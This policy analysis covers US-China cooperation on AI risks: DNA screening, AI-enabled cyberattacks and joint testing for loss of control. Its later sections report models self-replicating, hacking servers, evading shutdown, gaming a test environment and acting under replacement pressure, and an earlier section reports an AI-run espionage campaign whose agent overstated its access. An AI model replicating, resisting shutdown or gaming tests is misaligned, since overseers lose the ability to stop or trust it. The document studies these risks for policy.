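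### Objections and replies

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, James Lewis (2026) considers an agreement on AI and biological weapons unrealistic. He argues that the nuclear agreements of the Cold War grew out of a shared fear, but that China does not seem to want a serious discussion with the United States about AI's risks and might negotiate only to slow American progress. He also thinks AI changes little, because biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker.

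Lewis wrote in August, before the New York talks. Those talks produced no limits, but they weaken his claim that China won't engage. His point about unpredictability applies better to governments than to a small group that wants mass deaths and does not expect to survive. He also says that the only uses of biological weapons have been two small attacks by religious groups. That overlooks the Japanese army, which spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, so Chinese leaders already know that such weapons can be used.

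Sharing tests could spread dangerous information. A list of questions that only a weapon-maker would need to answer reveals what weapon-makers find difficult. Knight and Singer's rule of sharing methods but not contents reduces that danger but makes the results harder to compare, since each government would have to trust that the other's secret questions were hard enough. Harmless laboratory tasks avoid part of the problem, but they are slow and expensive.

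The two governments also suspect each other's research. The State Department has for years questioned in its annual compliance reports whether China is complying with the Convention, and Chinese officials have demanded explanations of American military laboratories, especially Fort Detrick in Maryland. NTI adds that the AI race could worsen these suspicions. If Washington says it intends to dominate a technology with military uses and keep China out, Beijing may suspect the worst about American intentions in biology too, and may begin work of its own that alarms Washington.

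Outsiders can rarely settle such suspicions, because defensive research uses many of the same organisms and methods as a weapons programme. Lewis recalls that in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. An agreement limited to non-state actors would not require either government to judge the other's laboratories. It would do nothing about a secret state programme, and neither side should claim that it does.

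The United States and China also disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In April 2025 the White House put up a website asserting that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The same month China published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. Experts advising the World Health Organization said in June that they could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not supplied the information they had requested. Trump introduced his verification proposal by blaming the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". Any plan that involves inspecting laboratories or assessing past research is likely to run into the same dispute.

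### Why DNA screening holds up best

Mandatory screening of DNA orders avoids more of these problems than the other proposals do. Neither government would have to open a military laboratory or agree on where COVID-19 came from. China would not have to restrict its open-weight models, because screening applies to the order, whatever software the buyer used. Screening would also help if AI turns out to be more useful to novices than the 2025 trials found, or if someone attempts an attack without AI.

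Sharing is also less hazardous. Companies in both countries already have lists of dangerous organisms, so the governments could agree on which organisms every company must check for and how to verify customers. They would need to be more careful about sharing known weaknesses in the screening software. Both sides of the NTI dialogue have endorsed mandatory screening "aligned with respective domestic laws", which would let each government write and enforce its own rules.

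Screening does not stop a government, or someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory, and it can miss a sequence unlike anything on its lists. Some laboratories also have machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the rules would have to cover sales of those machines. Shared tests of AI models would still be useful, especially for design tools that might produce unfamiliar sequences.

The main difficulty at present is that the United States can't credibly ask China to impose a legal duty that Congress has not imposed on American companies. If the Senate bill became law, Washington could propose that China adopt an equivalent rule and that companies in both countries refuse to export synthetic DNA to customers they have not checked. Both countries have large DNA synthesis industries, so suppliers elsewhere that wanted to sell to them would have a reason to adopt the same standard.

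## AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Both governments have renounced biological weapons, but both hack for espionage and prepare to use hacking in a war. They could agree to act together against criminals who use AI to attack banks, hospitals or power companies, and they could separately agree to limit their own AI-enabled attacks on each other's critical infrastructure. Joint action against criminals is easier because neither government has to give up a capability it wants. Limiting their own attacks would require that, and neither could easily check whether the other was complying.

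### How far AI has changed attack and defence

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a statement quoted by The Daily Signal. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. Anthropic said people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, and that only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

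The AI regularly claimed access it did not have or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results, which slowed the campaign, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* by the AI security company Irregular. Irregular also found that models were improving fast. Frontier models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking problems until mid-2025 and reached 60 percent by late autumn, Just Security reports.

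In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article reposted by QOSHE, reports that the model found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Singer notes that Mythos and other recent models found flaws that experts had missed for decades. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Anthropic decided not to release Mythos generally. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

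The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning flaws into working attacks, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The defenders' head start was short, because on 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

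Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. The firm counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had a recorded repair. According to the French site Clubic, VulnCheck also attributes to AI most of a surge in recorded flaws of all kinds, which passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so criminals or governments are using about twice as many flaws.

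AI helps most where an organisation has enough engineers to fix the flaws it finds. Lawder reported that the US Treasury planned to extend its help from the largest banks to regional and community banks. Just Security expects regional utilities, healthcare providers and the maintainers of free software to be especially vulnerable because they already struggle to keep up. The free-software project cURL stopped paying people to report flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated reports.

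### Joint action against criminals

Washington's proposal that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" was mainly meant to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post. If an American company catches a ransomware gang using its model and closes the account, the gang can switch to a Chinese company's model the same day unless someone has warned that company.

Others want governments to do more. Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, has proposed real-time monitoring of AI agents and a joint framework to prevent attacks, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The Center for American Progress considers self-policing insufficient after the laboratory escapes of 2026. It suggested that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face intrusion and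 take their questions. Xiao would add cooperation against AI-enabled fraud and an agreed list of protected infrastructure types.

A single cyberattack can harm both countries. In November 2023, a ransomware gang attacked the New York arm of China's largest bank, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. In Hass and Chan's written interview, Kyle Chan describes both countries as potential targets of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure.

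Neither country's military needs ransomware gangs for its war plans, so either government loses little by helping to arrest them. Cooperation is also easy to observe. If American police send China evidence about a gang, they will know within months whether anyone made an arrest or closed an account. If nothing happens, they can stop sending evidence, having given up only some information.

The United States and China have discussed cooperating against cybercrime since at least 2015. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year. Soon afterwards, an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, recommended that the two countries also discuss joint measures to keep cyber capabilities from non-state actors, and warned that the dialogue would last only if it became routine.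 Ministers had met three times by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, in October 2017, and lapsed as relations worsened.

Some criminals also work for governments. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers and several employees of a private hacking company, i-Soon. The prosecutors said the hackers worked both at the direction of Chinese security agencies and on their own initiative, selling what they stole. China's police would be reluctant to arrest their own contractors, and American investigators would not want to show those police how they track hackers. The two countries also have no extradition treaty. Cooperation will probably work best against gangs with no government customers, such as those that run scams or hold hospital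 records to ransom.

Rivalry between companies is another obstacle. According to The Jerusalem Post, Washington also planned to raise distillation, the training of a model on a more powerful model's answers, at the same talks. Anthropic would have to share warnings about criminals with Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that the White House had accused of stealing from Anthropic by distilling one of its models.

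### Whether to share knowledge of a weakness

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries separately and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

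A government that learns of such a weakness early can keep it secret and try to read a rival's messages, or share it so that everyone can repair their systems. Washington seems to have chosen something in between. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the United States had briefed it and confirmed that the discovery was new and concerned algorithms now in use. There is no public sign that Washington has briefed Beijing.

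Keeping details of the weaknesses from China might give American intelligence a temporary advantage. It would also make it harder for Chinese banks, many of which do business with American banks, to judge which systems to repair first. Some Chinese government and banking systems use China's own algorithms, and it is unclear from the public statement whether the weaknesses affect those too.

The advantage may not last, since two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research.

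A government that found a way to break a cryptographic algorithm could tell the other to replace it, and by when, but keep the mathematics secret until most users had switched. This would help protect both countries from criminals, and it would test whether either government values a safer banking system more than a way to spy. Even naming the algorithm is risky, however, because it tells the other side's mathematicians where to look for the flaw.

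### What each side accuses the other of

Mutual restraint would have to start from what the two states already appear to be doing. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group it considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Armis, a cybersecurity company, the group has been active since at least 2021 and entered American power grids and communications networks. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had also entered transport and water systems and had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

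The hackers' targets did not look like those of ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. Gaining access in advance like this is called pre-positioning. China denied the accusation. Its computer virus emergency centre first described Volt Typhoon as a criminal ransom group, and later said that American agencies had invented the story.

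*The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, a Chinese foreign ministry official indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present reportedly took the remark as both an admission and a warning. China has not confirmed the account, which rests on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, Beijing uses its access partly to deter the United States and would want a lot in return for giving it up.

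China makes similar accusations against the United States. According to China Daily, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that the United States had attacked China's critical infrastructure and set up access to it even before the development of AI. She was responding to reports that American officials were talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power facilities, to prepare for cyberattacks in a conflict. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that supplies China's standard time, on which banks and power grids depend.

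Outsiders cannot confirm most of this, but the general charge is plausible. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promises to adopt AI agents quickly for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security. Neither country could claim that only the other needs restraint.

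### The proposed limits and the 2015 UN norm

A voluntary international norm against attacking critical infrastructure already exists, but nobody enforces it. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed that no state should conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" in breach of international law. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to follow the group's report. The United States had proposed the rule as a peacetime norm, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2019 that shared worries about cybercrime and cyberterrorism had helped the governments agree.

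Three further limits would apply specifically to AI or to code that acts by itself.

| Proposed limit | What it adds to the UN norm | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-run attacks on power, water, hospitals, banks or nuclear command | Names the targets and could also apply in wartime | Attacks run by people; spying; planted access |
| A person approves each operation | Makes someone responsible for the decision | Any attack a person approves |
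| No code that spreads by itself | Covers damage that nobody intended | Attacks aimed at one network |

Tianjiao Jiang's red lines on nuclear command and critical infrastructure come closest to a limit on AI-run attacks. The UN norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure lets each country decide what counts as critical, so two governments could disagree about whether it covers a bank. A list would settle that. But the norm applies whether a person or an AI causes the damage, while a limit on AI-run attacks alone would permit a person to carry out the same attack. The new rule would therefore need to say that the UN norm still applies. Just Security recommends this approach, with states promising not to use highly autonomous hacking agents against nuclear command systems and affirming that existing norms on infrastructure also cover such agents.

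AsiaOne reported that Melanie Sisson proposed requiring human approval because an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. A proposal in Just Security would require senior officials to authorise high-risk American operations by autonomous agents, with a written assessment of the risks. The UN norm does not address who makes the decision.

This limit might change little. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people approved the main steps and AI did most of the rest. A government could argue that a similar attack on a power company complied with the limit. To prevent that, the two sides would have to agree on what a single approval covers, such as one named network for a fixed number of days.

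A ban on code that spreads without human direction would close a gap in the UN norm, which covers only intentional damage. In 2017 the NotPetya attack on Ukraine, which Western governments attribute to Russia, spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and caused billions of dollars in losses. Under the norm, the government responsible could say it never meant to hurt anyone outside Ukraine. The ban would also constrain the United States. Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, spread by itself to computers far from Iran.

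These limits could go into the voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities that Xiao proposes. She presents the lists mainly as a way to prevent misuse by non-state actors, but they could also include actions the two governments will not take themselves.

A total ban is much less likely, which Just Security attributes to the military advantages. It expects that before the end of the decade it will be technically possible to build AI agents that can do work that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. An attacker could run many copies of such an agent against a whole industry at once.

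### What happened to the 2015 promise on commercial theft

The closest precedent for mutual restraint is a promise that Xi and Obama made during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal intellectual property, such as trade secrets and private business data, or knowingly help others to do so. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", which left out ordinary spying on governments and armed forces. Months earlier, the United States had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the security clearance files of millions of federal employees and contractors, a theft the promise would not have forbidden.

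Shortly before the visit, officials from the two sides were working on a promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, according to *US and China reportedly working on an arms accord*. That promise was closer to the limits now proposed, but the leaders did not announce it and only welcomed the UN group's report.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published the first detailed measurement of what followed the agreement. It examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China. The number of intrusions fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. FireEye still saw 13 of the groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

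There are at least four explanations for the decline, and more than one may be right.

- The promise worked, helped by an American threat to impose sanctions on Chinese companies just before the summit.
- Publicity had already raised the cost. In 2013 the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit, and in 2014 American prosecutors charged five of its officers.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption, which made it harder for military hackers to work for private customers.
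- The hackers became better at hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so more skilful hacking would also have looked like a decline.

The promise probably doesn't deserve most of the credit, because FireEye found that the decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. The threat of sanctions also came too late to have started the decline, although the threat and the promise may both have kept the numbers low afterwards.

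The restraint did not last. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three Chinese hackers with stealing business secrets from companies including Siemens and Trimble, in a campaign that lasted until that May. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security over the theft of data from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies, and American officials said this violated the agreement. China denied it.

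The 2015 agreement not to steal secrets for companies has a mixed record, and it was an easier case than a promise to leave power grids alone. The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it gave up nothing by promising not to. A promise about power grids would take away an option that both countries' armed forces seem to want. The threat of sanctions also gave China a strong reason to agree in 2015, and advocates of limits on AI-run attacks have not identified any comparable pressure on either side.

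The 2015 promise also depended on intent. To prove a breach, investigators had to show that a government had ordered the theft and meant to help its companies, which is hard when the stolen design is for an aircraft engine with military uses. Human approval would be even harder to check, because it happens inside the attacker's offices. A victim may also be unable to tell whether a person or an AI agent ran an attack. The ban on self-spreading code would be easier to check, since engineers anywhere can examine a sample and see whether it copies itself, though they would still have to work out who released it.

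### Why restraint is hard to observe

Working out who carried out an attack is called attribution. Investigators compare the hackers' tools, rented computers and working hours with those in earlier cases, and look for mistakes the hackers made. Intelligence agencies may also have intercepted messages. They rarely publish their best evidence because doing so would reveal how they got it, so the accused government can deny involvement and other countries have to decide whom to trust.

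AI makes several of these clues less useful. An agent can work at any hour, and two governments using the same model may leave similar traces. The Carnegie Endowment cites a security lapse at a platform where 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly 90 AI agents each, and concludes that it is harder to find out who is responsible when machines act at scale for a few people. AI can also help identify attackers, because a company that runs its own model keeps records. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service. Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record.

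Planted access causes a separate problem because spying on a power grid, like spying on a nuclear command network, can look much like preparing to attack it, and a single command can turn one into the other. The UN norm does not clearly forbid either, because nothing has been damaged. If the two governments agreed to withdraw from each other's grids, neither could prove that it had left, since nobody can list every hidden way into a network. Old code found a year later could look like cheating even if the government that planted it had forgotten about it.

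AI may also give both sides more reason to secretly gain access to each other's networks in advance. According to QOSHE's article, AI agents could soon lie dormant in important industries for long periods before deleting large amounts of data. A government that fears this will search its rival's networks for signs of preparation, and the rival will see the search as another intrusion.

Brookings' *Secure Power* (2020) argued that the United States and China might agree to limit threatening behaviour inside each other's grids because both worry about their electricity supplies. The agreement could be written to avoid conflict with the American strategy of confronting hackers inside foreign networks. That would make it easier for Washington to accept, but it would probably leave some planted access to the grids in place.

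A promise not to attack infrastructure is easier to check than a promise not to hold access to its networks. If hackers shut down a hospital or a city's electricity, everyone will notice, even if identifying them takes weeks. Each government could keep its access and still promise not to use it in peacetime, much as nuclear powers keep their weapons and promise not to test them. The promise would mainly reassure each side about peacetime. In a war over Taiwan, when the access would matter most, both sides would probably use it.

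China Books Review's *Before parity* describes China's espionage and pre-positioning as a high barrier to trust, and argues that a credible conversation about control is unlikely until China has comparable AI. In the meantime, it recommends that the United States restate its red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure and commit itself to the same restraint. The United States could do this without waiting for a negotiation, but China would have little reason to believe the commitment while reports continued of American plans to map Chinese power facilities.

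Others defend the limits as protection against accidents. A government that sends an AI agent into a rival's power grid may lose control of it, so it has its own reason to require a senior official's approval. Just Security adds that past hacking between rivals has rarely escalated, partly because people ran the operations and could stop them. Each side would benefit from following these rules even if the other broke them, so this argument depends least on identifying who carried out an attack.

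Lonergan would judge the first steps between the two countries as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects arms control at this stage. China Daily reported that he told an October event that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and that he suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead. A declaration that a person must authorise any AI-enabled attack on a hospital or power grid would be one such principle. But the 2015 UN norm was also a voluntary principle, and the United States says Volt Typhoon's hackers were inside American networks within a few years.

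## Shared assessment of loss of control and autonomous replication

Both governments want to keep the ability to hack each other, but neither gains from an AI system that its own operators cannot stop. That makes loss of control a natural subject for joint work. Officials in both countries now treat the danger as real, but they are much less sure how close it is. In laboratory tests, models can already copy themselves to poorly protected computers, but no public test has shown that a model could survive on the open internet while people tried to shut it down. The easiest way for the two countries to improve this evidence together would be for each to run the same tests on its own models.

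### What the tests measure

Loss of control can be passive, where people hand more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer follow or correct them, or active, where a system behaves in ways that get round human oversight. Most tests concern the active kind. Researchers can't safely test actual loss of control, so they look for behaviours and abilities that could contribute to it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, including deceiving developers, resisting shutdown, gaming a reward instead of doing the task, recognising one's own situation, and autonomous replication.

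To replicate, an AI system has to obtain a computer, copy itself there and keep running. Replication is one of the easier parts of loss of control to test because evaluators can see whether a second copy is running.

| Ability | A typical test | What a pass shows | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computers | The model rents a simulated server or enters one that testers have left weak | It can handle the routine steps | It could pay, pass an identity check, or find and enter a well-defended machine |
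| Copying itself | The model transfers its trained parameters and software and starts a second copy | It can do the engineering | It could take its parameters from a company that guards them |
| Staying in operation | Testers shut down part of the system and watch how the model responds | It can react to a shutdown it notices | It could last for weeks against people trying to find it |

A model that passes each test separately may still fail at the whole task. If it had a 50 percent chance of completing each of the three steps, and the steps were independent, it would complete all three 12.5 percent of the time. Passing also shows only that a model can replicate when asked, not that it would try without being asked.

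### What Chinese and Western tests have found

The first widely discussed result came from Fudan University in December 2024. The researchers built AI agents on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and reported that the agents made a working copy of themselves in 50 percent of trials with Llama and 90 percent with Qwen. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), called for international collaboration. American companies had reported that year that their own models could not copy themselves.

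The main criticism of Fudan's test is that it left out the hardest step, getting into another computer, because the agents already had access to the computers they copied themselves to. The university's follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), replies that earlier studies tested only separate skills, while Fudan tested the whole process. Both points are fair, because Fudan showed that a model could carry out the copying steps in sequence, but not that it could get into a computer nobody had given it.

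The UK's AI Security Institute took the opposite approach in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in April 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover four skills: obtaining resources, extracting a model's parameters, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. That standard is generous, since a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of attempts would meet it. Models of that period still could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require, according to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026.

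In its first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models would copy themselves without an explicit instruction. It put 20 models in charge of an online service and increased the demand on it. The models most likely to make too many copies were moderately capable ones with weak safety training, most notably Alibaba's Qwen series, rather than the strongest models.

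In the February 2026 edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by telling each model to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. Of 21 models and settings, 18 started at least one extra copy in some trials, but only seven ever set up a separate copy that the shutdowns could not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 percent of trials, followed by the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 at 50 percent. One Google model made more than three copies in 80 percent of trials but escaped the shutdowns in only 20 percent.

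These results are hard to interpret because a human engineer with the same instructions might also have started extra copies. The models had permission to use the computers, and their job was to keep the service running. The test is therefore better evidence of poor judgement than of a wish to survive. Also, most of the models tested date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

The most complete public test so far adds the step that Fudan left out. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, told models to break into a server, copy a full AI system onto it and start the copy. The table gives the success rates for six of the models, both including and excluding runs in which the model refused.

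| Model | Released or type | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Chinese, open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Chinese, open-weight | 33% | 27% |

In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model moved through four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave it one instruction at the start and did nothing more.

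The conditions were easy. Each server had one simple weakness, no defences and the expensive chips a copy needs, and the researchers told the model which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle. The American models also copied Qwen's parameters instead of their own, which their developers keep on guarded servers. Even so, the success rate within one family of models rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and the leading companies have released stronger models since.

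There is less evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues report that the UK institute saw no such attempts in its tests, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. In other experiments, some models tried to copy themselves after researchers put them under pressure, for example by telling them they would soon be replaced.

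Companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their own safety policies. Anthropic used to list it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a worrying result no longer delays a release. Governments that want regular tests of replication may have to ask for them.

### How far the evidence goes

Uuk and colleagues checked the quality of 19 studies of the eight ingredients. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which in their scheme means that evidence exists but has serious flaws, not that the danger is unlikely.

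They rated the evidence on replication lower, as "speculative", because the two studies they examined had conflicting results. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out Palisade's results. Those results would strengthen the evidence that models can replicate themselves, but not that they could do so against real defences.

No study in the review scored highly on whether its findings would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since a fully realistic test of replication would mean releasing a model onto the internet. Governments may therefore have to act on weaker evidence than they would want for other risks, because they might otherwise wait for proof that no responsible laboratory can produce.

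Another approach is to look for early signs. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) gives 13 frontier models a score meant to predict failures. The researchers then tested the models in contained scenarios for behaviour such as pursuing a hidden goal or working with other AI systems to get round a restriction. The score closely matched how often the models failed, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The same team designed the score and the scenarios, so an independent group, perhaps in the other country, should repeat the work.

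### How seriously each government takes the danger

Chinese officials have written about replication since 2024. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, said nobody could rule out future AI obtaining resources by itself, replicating, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China's national emergency plan also covers AI security incidents, though public accounts of it do not mention replication.

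On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan that said frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same post notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

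The warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about unequal access to AI, weak international rules and rivalry between powers. The essay does not call for slower development. It says distrust between major powers has blocked cooperation in fields including joint risk assessment, and it blames countries that overuse export controls and national security arguments. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Beijing may therefore see shared tests of loss of control as desirable, but not as a first step.

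Chinese concern also has a competitive side. In July, after OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website said more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. It blamed the escape partly on an American policy that puts the market ahead of safety. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably expect an uncontrollable model to come from an American company rather than a Chinese one, and fear that the resulting chaos could threaten the Party's rule. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to want American test results, though less reason to share its own.

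American officials speak of loss of control less often and less dramatically than Chinese officials do. Bessent has named uncontrollable AI agents as a subject for the talks. On 20 November, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but he did not explain what they would be. No American text on the dialogue mentions replication. The administration has worried more about criminals misusing models than about models acting on their own, so it may be easier to interest Washington in tests that cover both. Tests for replication would fit, because a criminal could also use a model that can copy itself from one hacked server to the next.

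China's commerce and science ministries have cited the same fear, saying that proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies were partly meant to stop AI from escaping control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Each government can thus cite safety to justify measures that also protect its industry, which is a reason to want test results that both accept.

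### The International AI Safety Report

Experts from the United States and China already share one assessment, the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned this review of the scientific evidence, led by Yoshua Bengio, after the 2023 Bletchley summit. Both countries were among those that nominated members of the panel that advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026.

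The 2026 edition describes what a system would need to escape control and finds that models still fell short. Agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and handled unexpected events poorly. They had shown an ability to resist shutdown only in certain laboratory settings.

The report has some influence in Beijing. According to AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited it in May 2026 when arguing that managing general-purpose AI had become a global problem. The institute also warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. A state-linked body that accepts the report's evidence could hardly object to discussing it with Americans.

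The report has two weaknesses as a basis for decisions. It reviews other people's studies without testing models, and it goes out of date quickly. The February edition said that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled every seven months on average, or roughly tripled each year. In May, Air and colleagues cited a newer estimate of about four months, which is an eightfold gain each year. Palisade's results came three months after the report, and the escape to Hugging Face came two months after that.

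### Five ways to assess the risks together

The two governments could go further than a shared review, and each further step would reveal more about their models.

| Form of assessment | What each side reveals | What each side gains |
|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | How it defines and grades the danger | Warnings and results that mean the same in both countries |
| Published methods | How it tests | A chance to repeat and criticise the other's work |
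| The same tests on its own models | Roughly how capable its models are | Comparable results without giving anyone access |
| Tests of the other's public models | How good its testers are | A check that does not depend on the other side's word |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | Its newest abilities and perhaps its security | A warning before a dangerous model is in use |

A dispute over the Chinese model Kimi K3 in August 2026 shows why a common vocabulary matters. The Straits Times reported that the model had bypassed a test environment of the British institute. *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, gives a fuller account. The company Frontier Security was using the institute's test when K3 found the answers on a website that the environment still allowed it to reach. Frontier Security blamed weak safeguards in the model, while the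 institute said that the test had been badly set up. The model attacked nobody, but an official who read only the word "escaped" could easily have confused the incident with the Hugging Face intrusion.

Uuk and colleagues describe a scale that would separate such cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. K3's shortcut would count as a "deviation", which is minor and easy to end. Loss of control that does serious harm is "bounded" if people can end it and "strict" if they can't readily do so. A scale like this would also help clarify the Chinese term for loss of control, which covers everything from a malfunctioning agent to human extinction. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed a dialogue on terminology, and the *Qiushi* essay complains that countries do not recognise each other's ways of grading risk.

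Researchers in both countries already publish their test methods without their governments' involvement. Palisade has published its software and records of its experiments, and Shanghai AI Lab has published the instructions it gave its models and the steps it counted. The exchange is useful because the two countries' testers study different questions. Palisade measured whether a model can replicate when told to, while Shanghai AI Lab looked at what a model does under pressure. However, a published test may end up in the training data of later models, which could then do well because they had memorized it, so testers usually keep some tasks secret.

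The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain from publishing its research on keeping models under control even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the techniques into their open-weight models.

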